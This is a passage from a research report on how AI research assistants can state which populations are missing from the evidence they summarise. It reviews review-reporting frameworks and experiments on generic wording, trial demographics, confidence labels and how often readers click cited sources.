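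In ARISMA, Moghaddam and Alipour require every synthesised sentence to be traceable to a verified data field or source, and someone has to check each claim that affects the conclusions. Review teams also keep a log of AI failures, such as over-broad summaries. Moghaddam and Alipour encourage teams to report the mix of languages among their records before and after AI filtering, which would help a reader judge an apparent gap. They treat population as an eligibility criterion, a data field and a possible category in an evidence map, but they don't require teams to state who is missing.

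ARISMA's rule for maps is that AI must not "invent cross-tab counts" or "infer absent categories". This fits a procedure in which people choose the categories and ordinary software counts the studies. But ARISMA classifies the population label as descriptive, so AI may fill it in and a person can verify it quickly, while sample sizes and effect estimates need line-by-line confirmation. For a gap statement, the population label is as critical as any number, since one study wrongly labelled "adults and children" can hide a gap. ARISMA lets teams audit all the entries in a field they consider important enough, and they should do so for population labels.

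ARISMA also shows how easily a citation can drop a finding's limits. To warn about overgeneralization, it cites the Peters and Chin-Yee experiment and reports that models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to overgeneralize. That figure was an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities, and it covered only three models.

### Developers' rules on confidence

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec direct models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for calibrated claims, which convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has, and counts unnecessary caveats as a fault.

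These rules concern confidence, but a statement can have the right level of confidence and still leave out a group. "The treatment probably lowers the risk" may be well calibrated for the average patient without telling a 70-year-old whether it applies to them. OpenAI's test could still help an assistant choose which gaps to mention. If knowing that the trials enrolled no one over 65 would change what this reader does, the answer should include it.

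The table compares what the various documents require about the people studied.

| Document | Written for | What it requires about the people studied |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on generality | Authors of studies | Name the populations to which the finding should apply, and justify them |
| PRISMA 2020 | Authors of reviews | Describe the included studies |
| PRISMA equity extension | Authors of reviews on equity | State how far the findings apply to disadvantaged groups |
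| GRADE | Reviewers and guideline panels | Judge the mismatch between the people studied and the target population |
| PRO EDI | Reviewers of randomised trials | Compare who should have taken part with who did |
| Joint position statement | Review authors and AI developers | Nothing directly |
| RAISE, as Thomas and Hair present it | Everyone involved in reviews | Nothing directly |
| ARISMA | Review teams that use AI | Treat population as a criterion, a data field or a map category |
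| Developers' rules on confidence | AI models | Nothing directly |

Almost all the requirements about people are in documents that were not written with AI in mind. McCulloch (2026) reviewed 79 sources on inclusive science communication and similarly found that no existing framework assessed both quality and equity, or dealt with the problems that AI creates for inclusion. Whitehead, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting the drive towards equity in evidence-based healthcare*, want reviews of healthcare AI to identify who was included, who may have been excluded and whether outcomes differ between populations. An AI research assistant could be given the same instructions for any review.

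### Objections

Some caveats are too general to be informative. Almost any study has "limited generalizability", and a model can write this without having read the paper. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025) gives some evidence that models write this way. When Google's Gemini Pro processed 246 articles from leading information systems journals, its summaries were acceptable, but its reflections were "hardly insightful". The paper also cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 commented on the implications of papers about seven times as often as human reviewers, and on novelty about a tenth as often. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured caveats about populations specifically.

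People write empty caveats too. In Treweek's second example, on improving older people's vision to prevent falls, the certainty of the evidence is very low. The note below the rating repeats that certainty is probably lower for other populations. GRADE has no level below "very low", so the note is of no use to readers.

An assistant can test a caveat by checking whether it would fit a summary of a different study. It should delete "The results may not apply to everyone," which would fit any study. It can keep "The trials excluded people over 65," which applies only to some studies and which a reader can verify. Treweek's note would also have failed this test, because he had used identical wording for the home-hazard studies.

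Long caveats can also bury the answer. Listing all 120 empty cells from the expanded inhaler grid would be accurate but useless. An assistant should instead mention one gap, or at most two, alongside the result and leave the others in a table. The ranking matters because the short answer will omit any gap that the assistant ranks too low. Ranking is easier when the reader has given their age, sex and illness. Otherwise, the assistant can put the largest missing group in the target population first.

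The objection with the most serious consequences is that stating a gap prominently could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that would help, because readers easily take "unknown" to mean "don't". For the invented treatment, if older people benefit as much as younger ones, withholding it from 1,000 of them would mean 100 extra cases of the illness. If it raises their risk by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 of them would cause 50 extra cases. A sentence that mentions only the missing evidence makes doctors more likely to wrongly withhold the treatment.

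The statement of a gap should end with what the reader can conclude, and that conclusion should depend on the reason, if any, for expecting a different effect. Where there is no such reason, the assistant can follow the default of Guyatt and colleagues and write: "The trials excluded people over 65, but there is no particular reason to expect a different effect, so it probably helps them too." This wording also suits the trial of a digital health programme for type 2 diabetes that excluded pregnant women. "Safety in pregnancy is unknown" would be literally true, but it would make a 16-week course of online support sound like an untested drug.

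The assistant should be more direct when there is a good reason. When the omicron variant appeared, understating the gap in the covid-19 antibody trials to protect access to treatment would have encouraged doctors to keep giving drugs that had probably stopped working.

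## Do readers act on the limits they are told about?

Telling readers about a gap is useful only if they notice it and take it into account. Researchers have tested how readers respond to the wording of a finding, the make-up of a trial's sample, and confidence marks on AI answers. Only the experiments on samples told readers that a group was largely missing, so applying the other findings to evidence gaps is an extrapolation.

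### How people and models read a generic

In *Generics in science communication*, Uwe Peters, Benjamin Chin-Yee and three co-authors took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They wrote a generic version of each, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". They preregistered their hypotheses.

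The participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person saw six conclusions in each form and rated, on five-point scales, how broadly the finding applied (from only the people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to engage with it, for example by sharing it. The team also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

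The table shows how the ratings differed from those for generics, averaged over everyone, including the models.

| Wording | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Writing findings in the past tense made them seem narrower, with almost no downside. Hedging also made them seem narrower, but it made them less believable. The breadth ratings may partly reflect how sweeping a sentence sounds rather than whether readers would apply it to themselves, and Peters's team didn't separate the two.

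The team had expected laypeople to interpret the conclusions most broadly, but the two models interpreted them even more broadly. This table shows how much each group's breadth ratings differed from laypeople's.

| Group | Published figure | Generics only (estimate) | Past tense only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.59 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
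| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.43 | +0.71 |

The published figures are more likely averages over the three wordings than differences on generics, which is how the paper presents them. They are almost identical whether or not the statistical model lets the effect of wording vary by group. Differences on generics alone should have changed, because wording clearly affected the groups differently. The two columns of estimates are based on the figures being averages. If they are, psychologists and laypeople nearly agree about generics and disagree mainly about the past tense.

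On a rough calculation from the same figures, using the past tense instead of a generic lowered laypeople's ratings of breadth by about a quarter of a point and psychologists' by about three-quarters. The models' ratings hardly changed. Psychologists seem to read the past tense as limiting a result to its sample, while laypeople mostly still apply the result to other people. Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier proposal that AI models report results in the past tense would therefore help experts more than the public.

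The team also asked which wording best suits a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the generic. Many dismissed "might" as too vague, which could partly explain why hedging lowered credibility. One person noted that the past tense can sound as if a treatment used to work and no longer does. DeepSeek's choices usually matched the humans', but ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time and wrote in one answer that hedging can "dilute the message".

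Attributing a claim to a study doesn't always lead readers to interpret it more narrowly. In the earlier work by DeJesus and colleagues, undergraduates often judged claims introduced by "shows" or "demonstrates" to be at least as general as plain generic statements.

### Telling doctors and patients who took part

Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether readers act on a statement about a missing group. In *Representation and Extrapolation*, they told American doctors and patients what share of a trial's participants were Black.

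The 137 doctors, all in primary care, each rated eight hypothetical diabetes drugs. The descriptions varied in the share of Black trial participants, from 0% to 35%, and in how much the drug lowered A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, doctors' intention to prescribe rose by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings were), about half the effect of an extra 0.44-point fall in A1c. The response was close to zero among doctors who didn't routinely see Black patients, and it grew with the share of Black patients in a doctor's practice. This suggests that doctors were considering whether the trial fitted their own patients, not simply rewarding diverse trials.

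The 275 patients had high blood pressure; 139 were Black and 136 were White. Each read about a trial of a real drug at one of two sites. Under 1% of participants were Black at one site and 15% at the other. The average benefit shown was the same for both trials.

Black patients who saw the more representative trial rated it 0.78 standard deviations more relevant to them. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to expect the drug to work about as well for them as it had in the trial. After reading about the trial with almost no Black participants, only 33% of Black patients expected this, compared with almost 60% of White patients. The sample's make-up had no significant effect on White patients.

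Black patients' interest in asking their doctor about the drug also rose, but not significantly, so the evidence for a change in beliefs is stronger than the evidence for a change in behaviour. The doctors reported only their intention to prescribe, and 12,192 invitations produced 137 completed surveys. The descriptions also made the sample's make-up hard to miss, whereas an AI answer might mention it only in passing.

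The doubts may not have been justified. Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 290 drug approvals. About 80% had no separate results for Black patients, and 98.1% of the rest showed no difference in benefit. Another review of studies done after approval found that effects varied for nearly 20% of new drugs. Alsan and colleagues conclude that hesitating to extrapolate isn't clearly a mistake. Under the default of Guyatt and colleagues, however, most patients who discounted the drug were too pessimistic.

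Telling readers which groups are missing from the evidence can therefore change their beliefs and still leave them worse informed about their own likely benefit. Patients in the experiment weren't told whether to expect a different effect in Black people, so it can't show whether adding that information, as a good gap statement would, prevents needless doubt.

### Confidence marks on AI answers

Most experiments with AI answers test ways of showing the system's confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one with a starting dose five times too high. Different groups saw the answer with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources plus a confident or doubtful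 phrase, or no such information.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Confidence marks and correctness therefore had about the same, very small effect on what people believed. When participants learned the correct answer, their trust fell more if they had seen a high-confidence mark than if they had seen a low one, so overstating confidence can reduce trust in a system later.

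Expressing the chatbot's confidence in numbers worked no better than expressing it in words. People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave a percentage (85% or 30%) than when it gave a label ("high" or "low"), and the format made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the answers were. Lower trust isn't necessarily worse, since some of the answers were wrong, but the gap between high and low confidence didn't vary significantly with the format either.

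In interviews with eight other people, most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the figures meant. Some read them as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. Someone could easily misread "85% confident" as a sign that a treatment suits them.

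Neither Warren and colleagues nor Alsan and colleagues tested whether "fewer than 1% of participants were Black" has more effect than "very few participants were Black". Warren and colleagues compared ways of expressing confidence, and Alsan and colleagues always gave the share of Black participants as a number.

More detail about uncertainty can reduce checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

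| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people who saw scores for the reasoning steps used them to judge the answer and felt less need to look elsewhere. They also cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version of the hedge did.

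*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's actual reliability but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A statement about scope avoids part of this problem. A 70-year-old who learns that a trial enrolled no one over 65 can tell that the evidence leaves out their age group, even though the system may not have their age.

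Evidence from ordinary conversations also suggests that hedges have small effects. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify about 369,000 user replies to chatbot answers that made checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of replies, users asked for support or disputed the answer. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher. Chatbots may hedge more on answers that deserve checking, so the hedges may not have caused even these differences.

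### Few people open the sources

Most readers of an AI research assistant's summary won't open the cited papers, so they won't see limits that are described only there. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Users clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

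The 1% is probably a slight undercount because the researchers recorded at most three sources per summary. The data also covered Google searches of all kinds, and someone deciding on a treatment may be more careful.

In a small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Although their task was to judge accuracy, the students rarely used the references. They used them most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over references about 22% of the time and opened them about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

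The rate was much higher in the medical experiment, where people without uncertainty information clicked links on 56% of questions. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since Villavicencio and colleagues paid participants to answer hard questions and put the links and a search panel beside each one.

People report checking AI answers more often than browsing records suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Only 14 said they always verified.

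References may reassure people who don't open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, and that trust typically falls once they check. A 70-year-old woman could therefore find a general claim more convincing because it links to a trial that enrolled only men under 65.

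### Do warnings wear off?

Designers of AI tools worry that people will stop noticing a warning that appears every time. Their evidence comes mainly from computer security, where people can stop paying attention to repeated warnings. The studies of AI answers described here didn't measure whether a reader responds less to a warning the tenth time than the first.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that flagged problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented content, and highlighted the relevant passage. Nearly all reported greater awareness of potential harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Self-reported awareness is therefore a poor test of whether a gap statement works.

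A warning can also reassure readers instead of making them cautious. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports an exploratory survey of 52 people, some of whom read disclaimers on AI content as a sign of honesty. A standard line such as "results may not apply to everyone" seems most likely to be ignored or to reassure, because it looks the same whatever the evidence. A sentence naming the missing group should help keep readers' attention because it changes from one answer to the next, but this is a guess based on the security research.

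### Change the claim or add a warning?

With the probiotics result from the start of this report, an AI research assistant could keep the general claim and add a warning: "Probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics. Results may vary with age." Or it could narrow the claim: "In children under five on antibiotics, probiotics reduced diarrhoea."

The evidence favours changing an overbroad claim over adding a warning to it. Everyone who reads the changed claim sees the limit, even if they don't open a source or finish the answer. In the generics experiment, using the past tense also did not reduce credibility. A warning relies on readers to correct the claim themselves, and the small effects of confidence marks suggest that many won't.

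But a narrower claim may not be enough for laypeople, who still read past-tense findings quite broadly. The parent of a ten-year-old could also overlook the words "under five", or wrongly conclude that probiotics had failed in older children, whom the claim doesn't cover.

A separate sentence about the missing group can supply that. The large shift in Black patients' beliefs suggests that a concrete fact about readers' own group influences them more than a general sign of uncertainty, although the experiments measured different things in different people. The same result is also a reason for care with such sentences, because they can put people off treatments that would help them. No experiment described here compared a narrower claim, an added warning, and both together.

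Until someone does, the safest choice is to always limit the claim to the people studied, and to add a sentence about the missing group when the reader may belong to it. For the ten-year-old's parent, the answer would be: "In children under five on antibiotics, probiotics cut the share who got diarrhoea from 22.3% to 8.9%. Trials in older children were too small to show whether probiotics help them."
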